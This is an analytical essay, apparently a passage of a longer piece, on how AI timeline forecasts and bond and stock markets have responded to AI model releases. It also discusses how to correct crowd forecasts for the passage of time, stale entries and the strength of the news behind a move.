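Bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model release. The table gives p-values, corrected for testing many kinds of bond. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if releases had no effect.

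| Test | All 30 releases | Median moved earlier (17) | Median moved later (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dates, 15 trading days each side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates, 30 trading days each side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted yields, 15 trading days each side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted yields, 30 trading days each side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around releases when the Metaculus median moved earlier. Around the others, the changes in yields were indistinguishable from chance. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall most when the median date moved earlier by the most. The rank correlation between changes in the date and changes in the ten-year Treasury yield was 0.50 (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). With 30 trading days on each side, the correlation was only 0.15 (corrected p = 0.44).

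The correlation could be weaker in the long window for at least two reasons. Over 60 trading days, bonds react to a lot of news about inflation, employment and central banks, which could hide a real connection with AI. Alternatively, part of the common movement may have been temporary. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

The yields usually started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. A few outside testers see models early, but their access is a less convincing explanation for a fall that starts two or three weeks ahead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

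Other news could also have moved yields. Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, collapsed four days before GPT-4's release. Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they dropped any one release date, though dropping some combinations of two or three made the results insignificant. The fall in long-term bond yields around "earlier" releases remained significant when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the random dates from days with central bank meetings or inflation reports.

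### Why good AI news might lower yields

Economists had mostly expected the opposite, that yields would rise when transformative AI seemed closer. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. Both groups should therefore demand a higher return for lending money.

Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 or 2.93 points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations because the changes are so large.

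Other economists have offered several explanations. AI may benefit mainly people who own shares, while workers who hold safe bonds become poorer and want to save more. Rich people, who save a larger part of their income, may get most of the gains and put some of them into bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, although the cost of insuring against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

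Economists disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower yields, so they can't say how far yields should move. The bond market therefore provides no benchmark for judging whether Metaculus users revised their forecasts too much or too little. The correlation in the short window suggests that investors and forecasters were responding to some of the same information, but both groups could have misread it.

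### Human-level AI by 2040

None of these explains why yields fell when the median moved earlier but didn't rise when it moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "later" releases may not have been bad news in every respect. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The forecast probability rose steeply in early 2022 and again after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023.

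| Movement on the general AI question | 2040 probability rose | Fell | Unchanged | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier (17 releases) | 7 | 1 | 9 | +1.3 points |
| Later (13 releases) | 3 | 1 | 9 | +0.5 points |

Even when forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI later, they became slightly more confident, on average, that human-level AI would arrive by 2040. The two questions have different criteria, and forecasters can expect AI to take a little longer while becoming surer that it will come within 15 years.

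Across all 30 releases, the 2040 probability rose ten times and fell twice. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that forecasters kept underreacting to good news. Nearly all the average change came from releases in 2022 and 2023, so the count mostly reflects one period of increase. A rational forecast that is already high should also rise more often than it falls, because its falls are larger than its rises. After autumn 2023 the probability had almost no room to rise, so the question provides little evidence about how forecasters have reacted to models since then.

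### Open and closed models

The bond results depend partly on which releases researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's study to 24 releases of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and 23 releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Yields on long-term bonds fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median closed model release and rose by a similar amount around the median open one. When both kinds were combined, the effect was about zero. Björkegren suggests that investors may expect the benefits of open and closed models to spread differently, or that companies may borrow more to build their own systems when open models improve. He also says that the two kinds of release may simply have coincided with different market news.

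The Metaculus median moved similarly around open and closed releases, so it doesn't explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how bonds responded to releases when the median moved earlier and when it moved later, which is hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. The samples differ, though. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 models from Meta and DeepSeek, they still found that yields fell around "earlier" releases, but the evidence was weaker. The evidence connecting the forecast to bond yields is therefore suggestive at best.

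### Shares in companies exposed to AI

Share prices react more clearly to new models, at least when researchers compare companies with one another. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 language models. They measured each company's exposure to AI by how closely its share price followed growth in AI use. Around releases by leading AI companies, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for common risk factors and momentum reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only borderline significant.

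Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no more around AI model releases than they would have around random dates. The index can stay still even if a release moves the shares of individual companies, because some gain while others lose.

Borri and colleagues found that exposed shares also did better outside release weeks, by an average of 0.34% a week between 2024 and early 2026. Investors might have taken weeks to understand what each model meant for these companies, which would be underreaction. But the extra return could also be a reward for risk, or the result of other good news about AI in those weeks. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the shares that rose most on a release kept rising afterwards.

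### Long runs in one direction

A forecast can move in one direction for months even if its changes around releases are unpredictable. The Metaculus median fell by almost 26 years in the year to 2023. If users had recognised the importance of the news at once, most of the fall should have come in a few large steps. A long slide could mean that they reacted slowly, but a series of separate surprises would also produce one.

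Individual forecasters have also moved together. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks the published median dates of 13 people, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself. The dates are for roughly when AI can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

| Period | Direction of most changes | Exceptions |
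|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Sooner | A few, including Tamay Besiroglu |
| During 2025 | Later | Only Benjamin Todd moved sooner |
| January to April 2026 | Sooner | None among those who updated |

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland made a similar change. The group reported slightly earlier dates again in its mid-2026 update. Its November 10 update is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

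FutureSearch points out that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, but the tracker's author admits to a feeling about which way the next one will go.

The tracker doesn't show how common such slow updating is. Its forecasters read the same news and often read one another, so 15 medians that move together are closer to one observation than to 15. FutureSearch also rounded the forecasts to four dates, and some of the forecasters were predicting slightly different things. That leaves three moves as evidence (sooner, later, then sooner again), and such a sequence could easily occur by chance.

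The forecasters had specific reasons for the turn in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, many had hoped that models trained to reason about mathematics and code would also get better at messier jobs, such as organising an event, but this mostly didn't happen. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models more time to think, and it would be too expensive to keep increasing that time at the same rate.

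Some of this pessimism looks excessive in hindsight. Wiblin, the same podcast's host, concludes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that extra thinking time had mattered less than people believed. He also cites an index of 40 AI benchmarks that improved two to three times faster after September 2024 than before, with no slowdown in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 was in line with the existing trend, but the public saw it as a failure. Then in December 2025 programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could finish substantial projects alone, and the mood reversed. Wiblin thinks moods about AI have swung "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality".

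This would fit Griffin and Tversky's finding that people give too much weight to striking evidence, since a disappointing launch is more striking than a steady trend. Todd also found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). But benchmark scores were only part of the evidence. In mid-2025, a forecaster could reasonably doubt that those scores would translate into practical work, even if later models weakened that argument.

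### The missing test for drift or reversal

Andrews and Farboodi do not test whether the forecast later drifts or reverses. They measure the total change from before a release until weeks after it, which combines the first reaction with any later correction. Suppose the median jumps two years earlier on the day of a release and then moves back by one year. The total change is the same as if the median had gradually moved one year earlier, although the first case is overreaction and the second is underreaction. Bond yields stayed lower for six weeks on average, which is some evidence against a quick and complete reversal in the bond market, but it doesn't show whether the largest first reactions partly reversed.

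No published study appears to have tested whether changes in AI forecasts continue or reverse after model releases. The closest is *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, which compares each day's change in the community prediction with the next day's on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. On most of them, a rise one day tended to precede a fall the next, probably because questions with few forecasters are noisy. On the largest questions, changes tended slightly to continue in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, but this effect disappeared after two days. The questions covered many subjects, and most daily changes don't follow major news, so the result may not apply to AI releases.

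A direct test would use the regression

later change = a + b × first reaction + noise.

An analyst would use the probability that general AI arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2035, because the martingale property applies to probabilities and not to median dates. The first reaction could be the change from the day before a release to five trading days after it, and the later change could cover the next 30 trading days. In a regression of the later change on the first reaction, a positive slope b would indicate underreaction and a negative b overreaction, as with the error-on-revision coefficient. This is Nordhaus's comparison of one revision with the next, limited to dates with important news.

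As in the survey regressions, random error would push b below zero. To avoid this, the analyst could randomly split the forecasters into two groups and measure the first reaction in one and the later change in the other. She should also follow the same people throughout, because the community prediction can move when different users become active.

The greater difficulty is the small number of releases. With the windows above, at most 13 of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 dates can be used without overlap. If the forecast moves by about the same amount per day in both windows, b would have a standard error of around 0.6 with 13 releases and 0.4 with 30 independent ones. The test could then detect only very strong misreaction, with an absolute value of b above about 1.2 or 0.8, respectively. Adding other AI questions would help less than their number suggests, because the same release moves many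 of them at once.

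## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Researchers have also scored many older AI forecasts against outcomes. If forecasters underreact to each advance in AI, they should keep underestimating progress, even after raising their forecasts.

### Early Metaculus questions

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. These earliest scores showed no clear sign that forecasts lagged behind actual progress.

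In 2023 Metaculus scored predictions on 152 of its resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had an average squared error of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. On the 88 questions about dates and quantities, a similar measure of error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who considers every value in the allowed range equally likely. The community therefore did better than uninformed guessing, but these scores don't show whether it expected too much progress or too little.

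Prieto tested for that directly, using 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes. For each question, he checked where the outcome fell within Metaculus's forecast range. If forecasts are unbiased, half of the outcomes should fall above the median, a tenth in the top tenth of the range, and so on. The outcomes fitted this pattern overall, but forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems for AI) and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

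These errors cancelled out in the total, but they may not be equally informative about AI. Prieto points out that some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is therefore an early sign of a lag. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, so they provide little evidence about forecasts since then.

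### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

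The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. The figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
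| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. But both groups expected too much progress in two other technologies. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed. So a general habit of expecting slow change doesn't explain the AI results.

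Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either. A rule that assumed no change also did well, because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Since not all the questions were about AI, the overall comparison doesn't show how either rule would have done on AI alone, and it isn't good evidence that forecasters underreact to trends.

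### Four surprises or one?

If the four AI results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But a single advance in language models can raise scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading at once. If any progress fast enough to produce the Olympiad result would also have produced the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the Olympiad result alone, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts.

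The right figure lies between these extremes, so the superforecasters' record still looks poor, while the experts' record could more easily be due to bad luck. In 2022 a rational forecaster could have thought that AI would probably improve slowly, with a small chance of a boom. The boom came and made many reasonable forecasts look too low at the same time. This is the reverse of the usual peso problem, in which the unlikely event does not occur in the sample.

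Selection can also make forecasts look too low. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of ten milestones a 20% chance of happening within three years. On average, two will happen and the other eight questions will remain open. An analyst who scores only the resolved questions will then see only events that forecasters thought unlikely. The Olympiad question could have this problem because it asked in which year AI would win gold, so an early success could resolve it years before a late one. Questions about a score on a fixed date avoid the problem because they resolve whether progress is fast or slow.

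### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, an online publication, asked 421 forecasters to predict AI models' scores at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI reviewed their answers. In the table, the starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model where o3 had raised the score. The last column is the rise implied by the median forecast, divided by the actual rise.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected rise as a share of actual rise |
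|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

These forecasters were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on OSWorld and Cybench, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so they did not consistently lag behind progress. The accuracy of the RE-Bench forecast is a little uncertain, because the result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested.

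The forecasters' written explanations suggest two reasons for the miss on Cybench. Some forecasters noted how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the existing trend, which looks like underreaction. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. This mistake about the companies' behaviour would have lowered the forecast even if the forecasters had judged the models' abilities correctly.

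The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap probably came from an outdated baseline. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's baseline. The same growth from Epoch AI's estimate would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated baseline could account for about 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing faster than forecasters expected, by a factor of about 4.8 in a year.

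By contrast, forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The people in this survey also differed from those in the 2022 tournament. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their good forecasts of benchmark results may show that people who follow AI closely can forecast it a year ahead, not that forecasters in general have improved. But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no better than those who expected them later.

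### Asking the same experts again

Asking the same people the same question repeatedly lets researchers distinguish changes of mind from differences between groups of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 the panel forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

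The panel answered again nine months later, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. They had also been less accurate than the experts in the 2022 tournament, so they may have been catching up after reacting too slowly. But they could also have changed their forecasts because they read the experts' published ones. Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest, with 15% raising their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowering it by more than one.

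One upward revision isn't enough to show underreaction, because a rational forecast would also rise on good news. Nordhaus's test requires at least one more round of forecasts, and the error-on-revision coefficient can't be calculated until the outcome is known in 2040.

The panel's short-term forecasts are more informative. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was a large miss, but according to a reader's comment on the article, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved one each. With so few problems, chance could easily move a model's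 score by 10 points in either direction, and because the forecast concerned the best score, one model's lucky result was enough to raise it.

Another forecast concerned METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The longest horizon of any model was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had already happened, so the forecast could be right only if the best models barely improved for the rest of the year.

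These misses suggest that experts underreact to the trend in AI progress, but they don't prove it, because a forecaster can overreact to news and still forecast too low. Suppose the evidence justifies a forecast of 60% for a benchmark score, but an expert expects 40%. A new model then justifies raising the forecast by 10 points, and she raises hers by 15. She has overreacted to the model, but her forecast of 55% is still below the 70% that the evidence now justifies, because she started 20 points too low.

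But if a forecaster's starting beliefs are too low year after year, she is also underreacting in a slower way, by failing to learn from earlier surprises. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in Prieto's data, in the 2022 tournament and on LiveCodeBench Pro. These repeated misses are better evidence of a lag than any single miss, but different people made the forecasts, and the accurate forecasts for 2025 don't fit the pattern.

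### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median expert gave a 10% chance of this by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

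About 14 months later, on November 20, 2026, a mathematician named Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, with Anthropic's Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code, without a paper, and that two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

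This looks like a large underestimate, but it may not be one when the question resolves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also helped write the panel study, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The solution must appear in a suitable publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

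Under the two-year rule, the Clay Institute could not recognise Alpöge's proof before November 2028, even if he had published it on the day he announced it, so the answer for 2027 should be no. Mayland gave 2027 only 2% because of this rule. The median expert's 10% was too high by the formal criteria, but too low for anyone who took the question to mean a correct proof.

The answer for 2030 is still uncertain. The Clay Institute has awarded the prize for only one problem, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years after the proof was published. A similar delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof past 2030. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

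In their written reasons, some experts justified low probabilities by the two-year rule, which was sound. Others thought that AI would need a new design before it could do such creative mathematics, and the proof makes that view hard to defend. Many who gave high probabilities relied on a statement by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a problem that the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. The Riemann proof involved another company's model and another problem, so these forecasters were right to expect a breakthrough but partly for the wrong reason.

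Other questions have also nearly resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecaster who expected governments to intervene soon was right about their willingness to act, but received no credit for it.

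## How to read a move in an AI forecast

When a crowd forecast about AI moves, part of the change may come from the passage of time or from which forecasters updated that week. Readers should allow for both before judging whether forecasters overreacted or underreacted to news.

### Remove the effect of time

Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2027 and 2047, so her median is 2037. If it hasn't arrived by 2032, her forecast covers only 2032 to 2047, and her median moves two and a half years later, to 2039.5, although she hasn't changed her mind about how hard the milestone is.

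The shape of a forecast determines how fast its median date slips. If the probability is spread evenly over a range of dates, the median slips by six months for each year that passes without the milestone. If the forecaster gives a milestone that hasn't happened yet the same chance every year, the median slips by a full year each year. It can slip even faster if the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

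The general AI question has such a tail. In early 2025 the Metaculus community's median was April 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival before October 10, 2026 and a 25% chance of arrival after April 2038. General AI had not arrived by that October date, which ruled out the first 25%. The passage of time alone should therefore have moved the median to the midpoint of the remaining 75%. That point is midway, in probability, between the old median and April 2038, or roughly 2033 or 2034. But in December 2026 Metaculus showed April 15, 2030. The date had hardly changed in almost two years because forecasters had brought their expectations forward by three or four years.

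The same arithmetic makes forecasters' pessimism in 2025 look milder. Their median date for general AI moved from April 2030 to November 2033 that year. If they had spread the first quarter of their probability evenly over the months to October 2026, about 14% of the total would have been on dates that had passed by January 2026. Removing that share would have moved the median to mid-2032. The true share was probably smaller, since few people expected general AI within weeks. Perhaps a third to a half of the move required no change of view.

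Yes-or-no questions with a deadline need a similar correction, since their probabilities should fall as time passes and nothing happens. If a quiet year should have lowered a forecast from 40% to 32%, a forecast still at 40% has in effect risen by eight percentage points. A question about what will be true on a fixed date, such as which company will lead a ranking on December 31, doesn't need this correction.

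### Allow for old entries

A forecast that its author doesn't update reflects neither the passage of time nor new information. Suppose everyone expects a milestone in 2040, and news then justifies 2034. Forecasters who make up half the weight in the average update today, and the rest update next month. The average moves from 2040 to 2037 and then to 2034. Nordhaus's test would show one revision predicting the next, as if forecasters had adjusted too little, even though each moved the full six years when updating. Someone who sees only the average could still predict the second move, but would be wrong to attribute it to individual underreaction.

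How long this lasts depends on how the platform treats old forecasts. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The newest 60 or so forecasts get half the weight when there are 1,900 forecasters, and the newest 12 do when there are 100. A major model release could easily prompt 60 people to update within days, so old entries shouldn't delay a popular question's forecast for long.

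The weighting creates a different risk, because the people who update first may not be typical. If those most impressed by a new model update before everyone else, the community prediction will overshoot and then come back, even if the community as a whole has judged the model correctly.

A community forecast can also move because forecasters withdraw. In an example from Metaculus, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the prediction falls to 50%, though nobody has changed their mind. By default, the site withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its author renews it, which is about five weeks on a one-year question. The general AI question opened in 2020 and closes in December 2199, so the same rule, taken literally, would keep an untouched forecast for 18 years. Metaculus announced changes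 to automatic withdrawal on June 18, 2025, so anyone studying a series that spans that date should check whether the number of active forecasters jumped.

*Kairosis* proposes another way to combine forecasts, which is to estimate when the spread of opinion last changed and give the most weight to forecasts made since then. If a platform publishes individual forecasts, a reader can simply compare the same people's forecasts before and after the news.

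### Compare the news with the question's criteria

The general AI question requires a single system to pass the Turing test, assemble the model car and show broad knowledge. Matuschak quotes a further condition, that the system be "unified", able for example to explain its reasoning or describe its progress while it builds the model. A brilliant chatbot and a separate program for controlling robots would not qualify, even if the same company made both.

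Suppose a forecaster expects AI to meet the language criteria in 2028 and the robotics criterion in 2031. If news leads her to move the language date up to 2027, her overall date is still 2031. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help was major news about mathematics, but it should move her overall date only to the extent that better reasoning will also speed up work on robots.

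Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI can serve as a check because, unlike its question about general AI, it doesn't require a robot. In mid-2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. News about chatbots should usually move the weakly general date more, relative to the time left. If both dates move equally, forecasters may be responding to the overall mood about AI, although they may also expect chatbots to help engineers build robots.

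Metaculus users can list factors that they think will hasten or delay the result. In December 2026 the top dozen included funding, export controls, a war over Taiwan and the AI Futures Project's November forecast, but nothing about robotics. A reader who has already updated on the models behind that forecast would count the same news twice if she treated the forecast as new evidence.

### Judge how strong the news is

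A reader can judge a piece of news by asking how likely it would have been if AI were advancing quickly, and how likely if it were advancing slowly. Companies stage impressive demonstrations in either case. If a demonstration had a 90% chance in the fast case and a 75% chance in the slow one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and a forecaster who began at 50% on fast progress should move to about 55%. A dry table showing that AI has kept to a steep trend for another year may be much stronger evidence. If that result had a 60% chance in the fast case and a 20% chance in the slow one, the ratio is 3, and the same forecaster should move from 50% to 75%.

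People in experiments overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. A ten-point jump after the demonstration is therefore probably too large, and a ten-point rise after the table is probably too small. Vivid news may also affect the reader's own likelihoods, so it helps to write them down before a release. On a thinly traded prediction market, one buyer may have moved the price without any news.

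The absence of an event is usually weak evidence. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example about the war in Ukraine. One theory puts a 2% chance on Russia using a nuclear weapon each time Ukraine receives a new type of weapon, and a rival theory puts the chance at zero. Someone who gives each theory a 50% probability and then sees three new weapons arrive without a nuclear attack should lower the probability of the first theory only to 48.5%. If the suspected risk from each new AI model were also 2%, three releases without an accident would be equally weak evidence of safety.

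### Decide whether to extrapolate

Suppose that after these checks, news still seems to have raised a probability from 40% to 50%. If the error-on-revision coefficient is 0.5, the best estimate adds half of the ten-point rise, which gives 55%. A coefficient of zero leaves the best estimate at 50%, and a coefficient of −0.5 lowers it to 45%.

The positive coefficients often found in consensus forecasts of inflation are a poor reason to use a positive coefficient for AI forecasts. The inflation consensus underreacts partly because economists have different information and submit their forecasts without seeing one another's new ones. Metaculus users can usually see the community prediction, and most of them read about the same model releases. If they share nearly all their information, averaging their forecasts will do little to hide individual overreaction.

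The data also differ, because inflation surveys provide a new outcome every quarter and the general AI question will have only one. Even with quarterly outcomes, the consensus coefficient for inflation fell sharply after 1984. No single positive coefficient can be right across the whole range of probabilities, because they can't exceed 100%. After a rise from 85% to 95%, for example, a coefficient of 0.5 would imply certainty.

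Zero is the sensible default until someone estimates a coefficient on similar AI questions, though the true value may not be zero. If it is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, a ten-point rise could be three points too small or three points too large, so the reader has no reason to adjust the forecast in either direction.

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the crowd's forecasts were less accurate on questions where they had moved more. The updates may not have caused the inaccuracy, since questions with many surprises are also harder, but a lot of recent movement isn't a reason to trust a forecast more.

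### Expecting to be more worried later

A reader may also expect her own forecast to move in a particular direction. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses people who became much more worried about an AI catastrophe after trying models such as GPT-4. He argues that if they had already expected models to improve this much, they should have been about as worried beforehand.

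His main example concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But while GPT-6 is still far off, she imagines that even a scary smart model would raise her estimate only to 20%, so she says 18%.

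In principle, someone could exploit this mistake. She would agree today that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe, because she expects to value it at $20 by then. When the model arrives, she values the ticket at $50 but has to sell it for $30.

The martingale property also limits how likely she is to become much more worried. If her estimate is 1% now, the chance that it will ever reach 10% is at most one in ten, because a larger chance would bring her average future estimate above 1%. In general, the chance that a probability will ever rise to x times its current value is at most 1/x.

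Carlsmith thinks he made the mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together, these imply a risk of about 8% if such AI is built, but he realised he would be more afraid than that when he saw it. He soon more than doubled his estimate, though he should have thought a rise that large was less than 50% likely.

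The argument restricts the average update, but the direction of a single update can still be predictable. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is no waterfall, there will be a sign after one mile saying so. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If no sign appears, which happens 80% of the time, the risk rises to 10%. Someone with a low estimate of AI risk can likewise expect to become a little more worried as advanced AI gets closer. A jump from 8% to 50% would need surprising evidence that the waterfall is large.

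The argument also depends on trusting one's later judgment. A person who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but this is no reason to raise her estimate today. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have more data, but says that whether to do so is a judgment call. The evidence on vivid news makes this trust the weakest part of the argument. If encountering a new model tends to cause overreaction, a forecaster should plan to correct her fear when it comes and adopt now only the part she can already justify.

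One reader replied that predictable updating isn't always irrational, and cited Farmer and colleagues' work on interest rates. The forecasters they studied erred in the same direction for years, but the pattern was visible only in hindsight, and the forecasters did not expect their next revision. The reply therefore applies to people whose past revisions all went one way, but not to someone who already expects her next one.

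Another reader pointed out that the early evidence was less clear than it now seems. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would have cost about $1 trillion by 2025, which suggested that progress would soon have to slow. The doubling time turned out to be more like six to ten months. People who moved their forecasts earlier after learning this were responding to new information.

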